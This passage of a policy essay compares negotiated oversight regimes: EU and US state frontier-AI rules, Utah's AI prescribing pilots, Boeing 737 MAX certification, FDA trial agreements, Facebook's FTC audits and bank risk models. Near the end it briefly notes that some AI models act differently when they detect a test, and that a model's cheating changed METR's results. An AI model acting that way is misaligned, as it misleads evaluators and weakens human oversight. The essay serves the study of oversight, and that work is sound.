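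The third draft committed signatories to independent outside assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations. The final safety chapter refers only to outside model evaluations, which are narrower because someone assessing the overall risk could also check whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence. A signatory may go without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early and could not appoint any. The second exception is reasonable when evaluators are scarce, but a company is also more likely to fail to appoint evaluators if it offers them unattractive terms.

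The Code requires "appropriate" access for evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something "more innovative". Because the Code doesn't specify what any of these involves, they have proposed three levels of access. Until the Commission decides what access is appropriate, each developer and evaluator will have to negotiate it.

Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, objected that model providers had received special access to the drafters through dedicated workshops. The Commission presented the Code as voluntary and offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.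 Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way and can expect more requests for information, which puts pressure on them to sign.

### Disclosure duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on publication. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

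That last duty could make a silent exit harder, because a developer would arguably have to mention an evaluator that tested the model and then left. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those same concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions. However, SB 53 doesn't require outside testing or specify what access an evaluator should get.

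New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December, they and Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million and bring the text closer to California's law. The act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

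Both states penalise false statements, so even an untested claim has some value, because a developer takes a risk by making a claim it knows is false. How much value it has depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a false claim is worth 100 million to a developer unless someone exposes it. California can fine a developer at most 1 million for a violation. By the reasoning of the inspection game, the chance of exposure would then have to be 100/(100 + 1), or 99%, to deter lying. The maximum EU fine for a company with a turnover of 40 billion would be 1.2 billion, which lowers the required chance to about 8%. Real fines are often well below the maximum, and the EU fine would apply to misleading the Commission, not the public. In the US, lost customers and other lawsuits probably deter more than the state penalty does.

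California also excuses statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. This rule may discourage developers from running tests, because a developer cannot lie about the result of a test it never ran. The duty to summarise risk assessments only partly counteracts this, since a reader can see that a test is missing but cannot tell what it would have found.

Some states are considering private verifiers. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a Connecticut law passed in spring 2026 lets the state approve up to five organisations whose certificates would help a developer in court without fully protecting it. A California bill that offered stronger legal protection failed. The essay argues that developers would usually choose and pay the verifier, giving it a financial reason to be lenient. It proposes compulsory liability insurance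 instead, so that whoever judges the risk loses money by underestimating it.

### Utah's agreements for single products

Utah negotiates product by product. Under the Utah Code, a "regulatory mitigation agreement" lets a company use AI despite a law that might otherwise prevent it, on conditions agreed with the state. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, negotiates these agreements with the agency that regulates the field.

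Before the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs an agreement, the company supplies a working demo that officials can try to break, along with the test cases from its own attempts to break it, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*. The two sides then meet to negotiate the terms. A company may propose its own safety benchmarks, but the office and the licensing agency have to approve them, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

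The first medical agreement, signed in October 2025, let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) provides for physicians to check the first 250 patients' renewals before a pharmacy receives them, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. It lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. To support its proposal, Doctronic cited a study in which its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 cases. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and the cases came from urgent care, which is quite different from renewing a prescription.

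The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members called for the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused the next day because physicians were still checking every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). But they had kept the power to change or cancel the pilot, and the state later tightened the terms. It removed two drugs and required 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, rather than 250 in total, before the pilot could move to its second phase. The original list had about 190 drugs, so the old rule could have been met with little more than one prescription for each.

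Other terms became looser, at least for a time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that the office and the company agreed to focus on safety data first and leave economic and public health outcomes until later. A few months into the pilot, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits.

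The early results show why a pass mark needs a careful definition. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended over the first five months. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of them found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Only disagreements went to a second physician, so the extra review could raise the score but not lower it. If the pass mark were 95%, Doctronic would fail on the first measure and pass on the second. The agreement with another company, Legion Health, requires more than 98%, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, and Doctronic would miss that mark on both measures.

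The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since begun an independent review. One founder also said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found many of its refusals too cautious. If it does, the results will be from an earlier version of the system.

### The Nolla Health pilot

Unlike Doctronic's AI, Nolla Health's can start a new treatment. Since October 5, 2026, its app has assessed acne from photographs and a questionnaire and prescribed from a list of creams and gels. Nolla was the first company to meet the medical board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

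Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, made between that office, the state and Nolla's parent company, lasts 12 months. Nolla may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. It may share patient data, with identifying details removed, with auditors vetted by the state. Every party must sign changes to the safety plan, so Nolla can block a new condition, but the state can respond by ending the agreement.

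| Stage | Review | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve each prescription before it goes out | Whether the AI agrees with physicians and refuses the patients it should | What happens when nobody corrects the AI first |
| Next 400 | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews its decisions every week | Whether fairly common errors reach patients | Rare errors and slow side effects |
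| After 500 | A physician checks at least 10% each month, plus all reported harms | Whether performance gets worse | Most individual prescriptions |

KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes the last check as weekly, but the state's FAQ lists it as monthly. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", which are cases it must refuse or hand off, such as those involving pregnant patients.

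Nolla's medical adviser had already said that the company tried more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* gives the company's figure of over 96% agreement with doctors. If that rate applied to 10,000 cases, doctors could have disagreed with the system in almost 400 of them, and the public can't tell how serious those disagreements were.

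### What 100 cases without a serious error establish

Suppose the first 100 cases contain no serious errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance of this is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%.

The result is therefore good evidence that the AI makes serious errors in fewer than about 3% of cases, but it doesn't show that the rate is close to zero. An AI that made a serious error in one case in 100 would have a 37% chance of getting through the first stage without making one, and would then make about 100 among 10,000 patients. The upper bound falls to 0.6% after 500 cases without a serious error, and to 0.1% after about 3,000.

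These bounds assume that later patients resemble the first ones, that the AI stays the same, and that reviewers notice every serious error. If a single reviewer notices only 80% of serious errors, the bound after 100 cases rises from 3% to 3.7%. Two such reviewers who miss errors independently would together notice 96%, which lowers the bound to 3.1%. A second reviewer helps much less if both work from the same poor photograph.

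With 100 cases, the 95% pass mark is also imprecise. An AI whose true rate of agreement is 90% has a 6% chance of passing, and one whose true rate is exactly 95% has a 38% chance of failing. A missed pregnancy matters more than a disagreement over which cream to use, so the separate rule on hard stops is probably the more important safeguard.

Monthly sampling can find a recurring problem but will miss most isolated ones. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five contain serious errors, a random 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one. After three such months the chance is about 80%. Sampling works only if the company doesn't choose the sample.

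### What legal powers change

Nolla could not lawfully have prescribed in Utah without an agreement, whereas a developer that rejects voluntary testing can usually release its model anyway. Nolla's weak position without a deal probably helped Utah obtain pass marks and the right to end the pilot, as the bargaining model would predict. But the office wants agreements too. Fostering innovation is one of its official aims, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* mentions about 40 new proposals. Companies can also approach other states. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and its co-founder said that Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes. If states compete for pilots, each will find it harder to insist on strict terms. The EU faces less of this pressure because a company that rejects its terms gives up a much larger market.

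Legal powers can also produce a better record. Utah publishes its signed agreements, so anyone can see what a company must report, though the patient data stay private. In California, companies must keep the full text behind each redaction for five years. In the EU, however, outsiders may have no record of a structured dialogue unless the Commission chooses to publish an account of it.

Utah can withdraw its permission and California can penalise a false statement, but of these authorities only the Commission has an explicit power to order access to a frontier model for testing. Even the Commission will often have reason to negotiate. It can compel a company to hand over source code, but it will learn more if the engineers who wrote the code are willing to explain it.

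## Agreements before approval in aviation and medicine

Nobody can sell a new airliner or medicine in the United States until a regulator approves it. This lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) demand a great deal of evidence, but both negotiate beforehand over what evidence the companies must provide. The FAA's agreements with Boeing on the 737 MAX helped leave the agency unable to check some of the most important safety claims about the aircraft. The FDA's agreements on drug trial design, by contrast, can make claims easier to check.

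### What Boeing and the FAA agreed

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. In 2012, Boeing applied to amend the 737's 1967 certificate to cover the MAX instead of seeking a new one. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must show that the parts it changes, and any parts those changes affect, meet current safety rules. It can claim exceptions, for instance where compliance would be impractical or add little to safety.

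The resulting list of rules, with their dates and exceptions, is called the certification basis. Certification plans set out how the company will show that it meets those rules. Issue papers record the negotiations over both the basis and the plans. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes the whole certification process as the result of negotiation.

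The parties did not always write down what they had agreed. The MAX's data sheet listed exceptions to about 40 rules, but none to the rule that crews must be able to use cockpit equipment safely. Boeing and the FAA had applied that rule to only part of the aircraft, but anyone who relied on the data sheet would have thought the rule covered the whole aircraft.

The FAA also lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA initially let the unit accept about 40% of the 737 MAX's certification plans. It later handed over more of them, along with safety documents it had meant to review itself. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that 87% of the certification had been delegated by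 2016.

Delegation has advantages because company engineers know the design and the FAA has few specialists. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. But the engineers' independence was in doubt. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a report for Congress, cites a 2016 survey of Boeing's unit in which almost 40% of respondents reported undue pressure.

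### How MCAS changed

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which affected how the plane handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to meet the rules for handling at high speed. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail.

In early 2016, after flight tests had begun, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The original specification let MCAS move the stabilizer 0.6 degrees at a time, but by the first deliveries it could move it 2.5 degrees, about half of the stabilizer's total travel, according to AVweb's *MCAS Certification Flawed*. MCAS relied on a single sensor for the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again five seconds after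 the pilots corrected it.

Boeing did not update its safety assessment as the software requirements changed. The assessment covered Revision C of the requirements, which dealt only with high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case, and that repeated activations were no worse than one because the pilots would correct each of them.

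This reasoning depended on how quickly pilots react. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a fault and three more to respond. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the stabilizer only 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which pilots should be able to overcome. But test pilots know which fault is coming. The review found no studies to support the four-second figure, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if they assumed less than one second, so Boeing could use the standard figure without testing it.

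Boeing's probability calculation was also unusually lenient. A failure classed as "hazardous" may have a probability of at most one in ten million. Boeing multiplied MCAS's failure probability by one in a thousand, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions. MCAS could then meet the limit with a failure probability of one in 10,000, since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. In the reviewers' view, the FAA had intended the one-in-a-thousand figure for choosing flight tests, not for this kind of calculation.

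### What the FAA knew, and why Boeing disclosed so little

The FAA's test pilots knew that the new version of MCAS now worked at low speeds, but the agency's safety engineers did not know how much more powerful it had become, according to The Columbian. The official who approved removing MCAS from the pilots' manuals told investigators that nobody had mentioned the changes, Insurance Journal (2020) reports. Boeing's written descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents, and its hazard analysis reached the FAA too late to influence the design. The FAA first received a full explanation of MCAS in January 2019, after the first crash.

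The Joint Authorities Technical Review team believes that fully informed FAA staff would probably have required an issue paper on MCAS. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. The FAA had the legal power to demand the analysis, but its staff didn't know enough about MCAS to ask for it.

Boeing had a commercial reason to make the MAX look as much like its predecessor as possible. It wanted pilots of the earlier 737 to need only "Level B" training, which they can do on a computer. Simulator training is expensive for airlines, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required it.

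The FAA raised the possibility that the many changes, taken together, might call for more training. Boeing replied that its earlier projects offered no precedent for this and that FAA guidance did not require considering cumulative effects. The FAA accepted that answer on January 26, 2016. Around the same time, the description of MCAS disappeared from the draft operating manual. The FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed was therefore not fully aware of the system and could not judge whether pilots should train for its failure.

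Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, MCAS responded to a faulty sensor. According to Elias's summary, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed economic pressure and a culture of concealment at Boeing, and poor oversight by the FAA. In a more restrained assessment, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that gaps in the process led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS.

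Both accounts can be right, because a company can conceal a lot when the review process relies on the company to point out what is new. Prosecutors later charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA about MCAS, and in January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million criminal penalty to defer prosecution.

| Safety claim | Where checking broke down | Who could not check it |
|---|---|---|
| Crews can safely use all the cockpit equipment | The data sheet omitted an exception | Readers of the data sheet |
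| Pilots will correct a fault within four seconds | Boeing used a standard figure that it did not have to justify | The FAA, without new tests |
| A failure of MCAS is manageable | Boeing did not update its safety assessment after flight tests | FAA safety engineers |
| Pilots of the earlier 737 need no simulator training | The manual left out MCAS, and the FAA agreed not to consider cumulative effects | The FAA's training board, airlines and pilots |

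A new type certificate might not have prevented this. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that it would not have produced a safer aircraft, and recommended closer scrutiny of how changed and unchanged parts interact. The sensor was an unchanged part that became much more dangerous because Boeing connected it to MCAS.

### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers of large aircraft must now tell the FAA about any software an aircraft needs in order to handle acceptably, and keep that information up to date. The FAA must check at several points during certification whether a system is new or unusual. Manuals must describe automated flight controls and explain what to do when they fail. The FAA may not delegate safety assessments until it has validated their assumptions about human behaviour.

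The law also addresses the commercial motive. Manufacturers may not offer customers financial incentives tied to the amount of pilot training, and supervisors may not interfere with employees doing the FAA's work. Airline pilots with varied experience must take part in evaluations. This last requirement was warranted because Senate Commerce Committee staff found that, even after the crashes, Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

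The maximum civil penalty for a manufacturer that withholds safety-critical information is $1 million per violation, equal to the discount on a single Southwest aircraft. The duties to disclose and update information will probably achieve more than the fine. But Congress could not fix everything by requiring disclosure. An expert panel set up under the act later made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, and the FAA accepts them all in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The Department of Transportation OIG still lists its own recommendation to update the Changed Product Rule as open.

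### Agreeing on a drug trial before it starts

A company developing a drug can ask the FDA for a special protocol assessment, a procedure that Congress wrote into law in 1997. The company submits its plan for the trial that will provide the main evidence that the drug works. The FDA aims to respond within 45 days. If the two sides agree on the design, the endpoint (the outcome the trial will measure) and the statistical analysis, they put the agreement in writing.

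Once the trial has begun, the agreement binds both sides unless they agree in writing to change it or a senior FDA official finds that a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness has emerged since the start. Under FDA guidance, the agency is also no longer bound if the company departs from the plan or left relevant facts out of its request. An agreement does not guarantee approval, because the trial may fail or reveal unacceptable side effects.

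These agreements make a claim easier to check because the company can't choose its measure of success after seeing the results. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, and the company measures ten independent outcomes. The chance that at least one looks like a success is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If the parties have named a single outcome in advance, the chance of a false positive stays at 5%. A positive result from the same drug and the same data is therefore much stronger evidence when the outcome was named in advance. The agreement also leaves the agency less free to raise its standard after a success, which gives an honest company more reason to pay for a demanding trial.

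A test agreed in advance can still measure the wrong thing. The FDA and the company Amarin agreed on a trial, ANCHOR, to test whether the fish-oil drug Vascepa lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, in patients already taking statins. The trial succeeded, but studies of other drugs had meanwhile cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides in such patients prevents heart attacks, and the FDA cancelled the agreement in October 2013. Amarin objected strongly because it had done what the agency asked.

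A much larger trial of Vascepa then measured heart attacks, strokes and similar events directly. Among 8,179 patients, 17.2% of those on the drug had such an event, compared with 22.0% on placebo, and the FDA approved the wider use in 2019. Some researchers think the mineral oil in the placebo exaggerated the difference. Even so, the trial provided much better evidence than a change in blood fats. Amarin would have had less reason to wait for that evidence if the FDA had been unable to withdraw from the first agreement.

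Approval rates would be hard to use as a measure of how much special protocol assessments help, because companies choose which trials to submit, and those that submit trials may have better drugs or more experienced staff.

### Evidence promised for later

The FDA can also let a company postpone some of the evidence. Under accelerated approval, which began in 1992, it may approve a drug for a serious illness based on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company usually has to run a confirmatory trial afterwards. The two sides discuss its design and timetable, and the FDA records the deadlines in its approval letter.

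The company has less reason to hurry once the drug is on sale. Patients also have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, so a confirmatory trial may be slow even when the company is trying to finish it. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), the health department's inspector general examined 278 accelerated approvals and found that 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Thirty-five of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. For many of the others, the trials were not yet due.

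*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, all for more than five years. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of them, or 43%. Yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, so at least nine conversions rested on other evidence, such as a delay in tumour growth. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved.

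Patients with few other options may reasonably accept this uncertainty, and some got an effective drug years earlier than they otherwise would have. But a drug that turns out not to work can stay approved for years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. It didn't work in a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, but the agency did not withdraw approval until 2023.

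Congress strengthened the FDA's position in December 2022. The agency may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and must specify the trial's conditions, such as enrolment targets and deadlines, by the date of approval. Companies must report progress every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Like Utah's staged approvals, the reform means more of the bargaining happens when the company still needs something from the agency.

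### Fixing a test and narrowing it

A special protocol assessment sets a test in advance, restricts what the company can do with the results, and leaves the agency with at least as much evidence as before. Boeing's agreement with the FAA on cumulative effects narrowed a test by removing a question the regulator had already thought worth asking. Accelerated approval postpones part of a test, and if the confirmatory trial never finishes, the test is narrowed too.

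Any agreed test leaves something out, so the difference is partly one of degree. The agreement for the ANCHOR trial fixed the analysis of triglycerides and left out heart attacks. Narrowing a test can also be sensible. If a manufacturer had to prove again that every unchanged bolt was safe, its engineers and the regulator's would have less time for the new software. An exclusion becomes dangerous when the reason for it no longer holds and nobody reopens the agreement. The FDA could withdraw from its agreement with Amarin when new studies undermined the endpoint. When Boeing made MCAS more powerful, the safety assessment did not automatically go back to the FAA.

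AI developers, like Boeing, often build a new version from an old one and may reuse the old safety argument. They may also rely on staff to stop a misbehaving AI agent, much as Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. A reviewer could test that assumption with ordinary staff who don't know that a failure is coming.

The comparison with drugs is weaker. A drug's chemical structure stays the same throughout a years-long trial, whereas a developer may change an AI model during a weeks-long review. The FDA has 45 days to comment on a trial plan, while the US government may have 30 days with a new model. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, but a drug has the same chemical effect whether or not the patient is in a trial. Nearly everyone agrees that survival matters, but researchers still disagree about which test scores predict serious harm from AI.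 Most current AI tests are therefore closer to surrogate endpoints than to survival, and agreeing on one in advance would not make it a good measure of danger.

An agreement made before testing would still prevent some arguments about the results. For example, METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed widely depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. If METR and OpenAI had agreed on a counting rule beforehand, readers would have known which figure to use, though not whether the rule was right. Because models change quickly, the agreement would also need to list the changes that require a new test, such as further training, access to new tools, or permission to act without human approval.

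## Agreed audits and inspections in privacy, banking and nuclear safeguards

Most bargaining over aircraft and drugs happens before approval. In privacy, banking and nuclear safeguards, the parties agree on checks of activities already under way, and these agreements often cover many years ahead. Some of what the checks missed has since been revealed by outside evidence, such as a data scandal or a national register of loans.

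### Facebook under the 2012 settlement

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Facebook of misleading users about who could see their information. Facebook settled, and the order became final in 2012. It required a "comprehensive privacy program", with an outside assessment within 180 days and then every two years for 20 years, according to EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

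In the letter it sent to the FTC with the first assessment, Facebook (2013) said that a PwC team of 13 had spent 15 weeks at its headquarters and held more than 65 meetings. But PwC examined only "Management's Assertion" that Facebook had a privacy programme that met "Company-specific criteria", not whether Facebook complied with privacy law.

The lawyer Megan Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, explains why these privacy assessments can be circular. Management asserts that its programme is reasonable, and the assessor relies on that assertion to certify it. A "test" might consist of asking employees whether a procedure exists. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar certificate to a high jump over a bar that the jumper designed. She writes, however, that with detailed enough criteria such an assessment would look very much like an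 audit.

Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, had criticised the assessments in 2016. The abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC's Privacy Assessments* starts from the premise that regulators can rarely fine dominant platforms enough to change their behaviour, so they rely on monitoring instead. The monitoring therefore has to be good. Gray cites Hoofnagle's doubt that Google's assessment under a similar order, 22 pages long in its redacted version, could cover everything the company did with data across its products.

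The best evidence that the terms mattered comes from PwC's assessments of Facebook, which let phone makers retrieve users' data. In 2013, PwC found only limited evidence that Facebook checked what the phone makers did with that data. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019), Facebook then replaced the control that PwC was testing with one that required manufacturers to agree to its data policy. PwC found no exceptions to the new control in the next two assessments. PwC assessed Facebook throughout, so its competence and fee aren't needed to explain why the exception disappeared. A manufacturer's agreement to the policy doesn't show whether it obeys the policy, though a Facebook spokesperson said the company had dealt with the original problem.

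PwC's access let it notice the weak monitoring five years before the public heard of it. According to TheWrap's *Facebook Failed to Monitor How Device Makers Accessed User Data*, the finding was missing from the version of the report that the FTC released in June 2018 and came out only because Facebook described it in a letter to a senator.

Scope was another weakness. In 2015 the FTC wanted PwC to verify how far its assessment had covered companies Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it with its own letter (Facebook (2015)). PwC said it had left out affiliates that Facebook ran independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls, and offered to speak to FTC staff directly. Two years later, the FTC had to ask about acquisitions again.

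### The Cambridge Analytica period

In 2014 a personality quiz app collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never used it. Its developer passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook found out in late 2015, during the period covered by PwC's assessment of its privacy controls, February 2015 to February 2017. The assessment (PwC, 2017) concluded that the controls were working "with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information.

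The dates in Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) show that the app had taken the data before this period began. A good assessment could not have prevented that, but it might have examined how Facebook responded after learning of it. It is unknown whether Facebook told PwC about it, according to MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook’s practices were A-OK*. Concealment explains part of the failure if Facebook did not tell PwC. Otherwise, the more likely causes are criteria that gave the incident no weight, or an assessor reluctant to upset a client.

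Gray points out that the FTC could also have used its existing powers to demand the documents behind an assessment or carry out its own, though it is a small agency with a limited budget. MLex notes that the FTC acted against both Google and Facebook after press reports, not after an assessor's finding. David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when it negotiated the settlements, told MLex that the agency would probably write them differently now.

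### How the 2019 order changed the assessments

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new FTC order (*Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief*, 2019).

| Term | 2012 settlement | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Facebook chose, and the FTC had to approve | Facebook still chooses, but independent directors, the FTC and the Justice Department must all approve |
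| Removal of assessor | – | Needs a majority of the independent directors on the privacy committee |
| Standard | Criteria written by the company | A detailed list of duties in the order itself |
| Evidence | Examination of management's assertions | No finding may rest primarily on management's assertions, and the assessor must name its evidence and explain why it is sufficient |
| What Facebook must tell the assessor | – | All material facts, plus a report within 30 days of confirming that an outside party misused the data of 500 or more users |
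| Assessor's files | Available to the FTC on request | The same, but the assessor may not withhold anything as confidential or privileged |
| Companies Facebook owns | Independently run affiliates left out | WhatsApp expressly included |

A dash marks a term that the sources here do not describe.

Under the duty to report misuse, Facebook would have had to tell the assessor about Cambridge Analytica. The assessor also meets the independent directors every quarter without management present.

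The first assessment under the new terms was much more critical of Facebook. In a report of more than 230 pages covering six months, the consulting firm Protiviti found the programme's overall design appropriate but identified "gaps and weaknesses" that required substantial further work. In its covering letter, Facebook (2021) called the change in outside oversight a "paradigm shift" and said it had given Protiviti extensive access.

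Facebook had hired Protiviti, as Insurance Journal (2023) notes, so payment by the client does not by itself guarantee a clean report. But the order was also stricter, the assessor was new, the privacy programme was only months old, and Facebook had just paid a record penalty. The FTC had also refused to re-approve assessors whose earlier work was "insufficiently rigorous", according to a letter from its chairman quoted in Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook’s Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019). The comparison shows that the new arrangement as a whole worked better, but not how much each term contributed.

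The public gained less, because the released version hid even how many documents Protiviti had read and how many people it had interviewed, as *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* (Swift, 2021) found. It also hid how Protiviti had tested whether outside apps exceeded their limits, the problem behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, replied that the FTC had decided on the redactions to protect commercial secrets.

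In 2023 the FTC cited the assessor's findings when it proposed tightening the order again, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*. Meta (2024) argued in its formal response that gaps in a programme do not make it ineffective, and that misusing the assessment would damage the FTC's future efforts. Meta has an obvious interest in saying so, but a company that expects a frank assessment to be used against it has reason to bargain for a vaguer one next time.

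Meta also argued that the settlement had given the FTC terms the agency could not have won in court. If that is right, negotiation made the company easier to check than a lawsuit would have.

Even under good audit terms, insiders will find some faults that auditors miss. The FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* describes a coding error that caused Facebook to keep sending data to apps people had stopped using. A Facebook engineer noticed it in June 2020, and the company told the FTC within two weeks. Protiviti cannot be blamed for missing the error, because its first assessment period had not yet begun, but reading policies and interviewing managers would probably not have revealed it.

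### Banks that measure their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, to absorb losses. Under the international Basel II rules, introduced from 2007, a bank can calculate how much capital it needs using fixed weights for each type of loan or, with its supervisor's permission, its own models. A model estimates the chance that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns this into a capital requirement.

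Under the fixed weight, a bank that lends €1 million to a company with no credit rating needs €80,000 of capital. If the bank uses a model, with standard assumptions about the loan's length and the loss after a default, it needs about €74,000 for an estimated 1% chance of default and about €56,000 for 0.5%. Halving the estimate therefore reduces the required capital by about €18,000, even if the borrower is no safer.

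To get permission, the bank shows the supervisor its data, how it built the model, and how earlier predictions compared with actual defaults. It must also show that its staff use the ratings when deciding whom to lend to. The supervisor can inspect the bank, require changes and attach conditions. The two sides also agree on a timetable for moving different groups of loans onto the models.

That timetable allowed Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), to compare loans already covered by approved models with loans still under the fixed weights, often within the same bank. They used the German central bank's register of individual loans. In the model-based portfolios, banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than the others, yet banks had to hold less capital against them.

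The recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis affected both groups of loans, so it doesn't explain the gap well. An honest modelling mistake is also an unlikely explanation, because the banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they were understating and so apparently knew those loans were riskier. Underreporting was also greater at banks that had more to gain from it. Behn and colleagues conclude that banks had adapted their reports to the rule.

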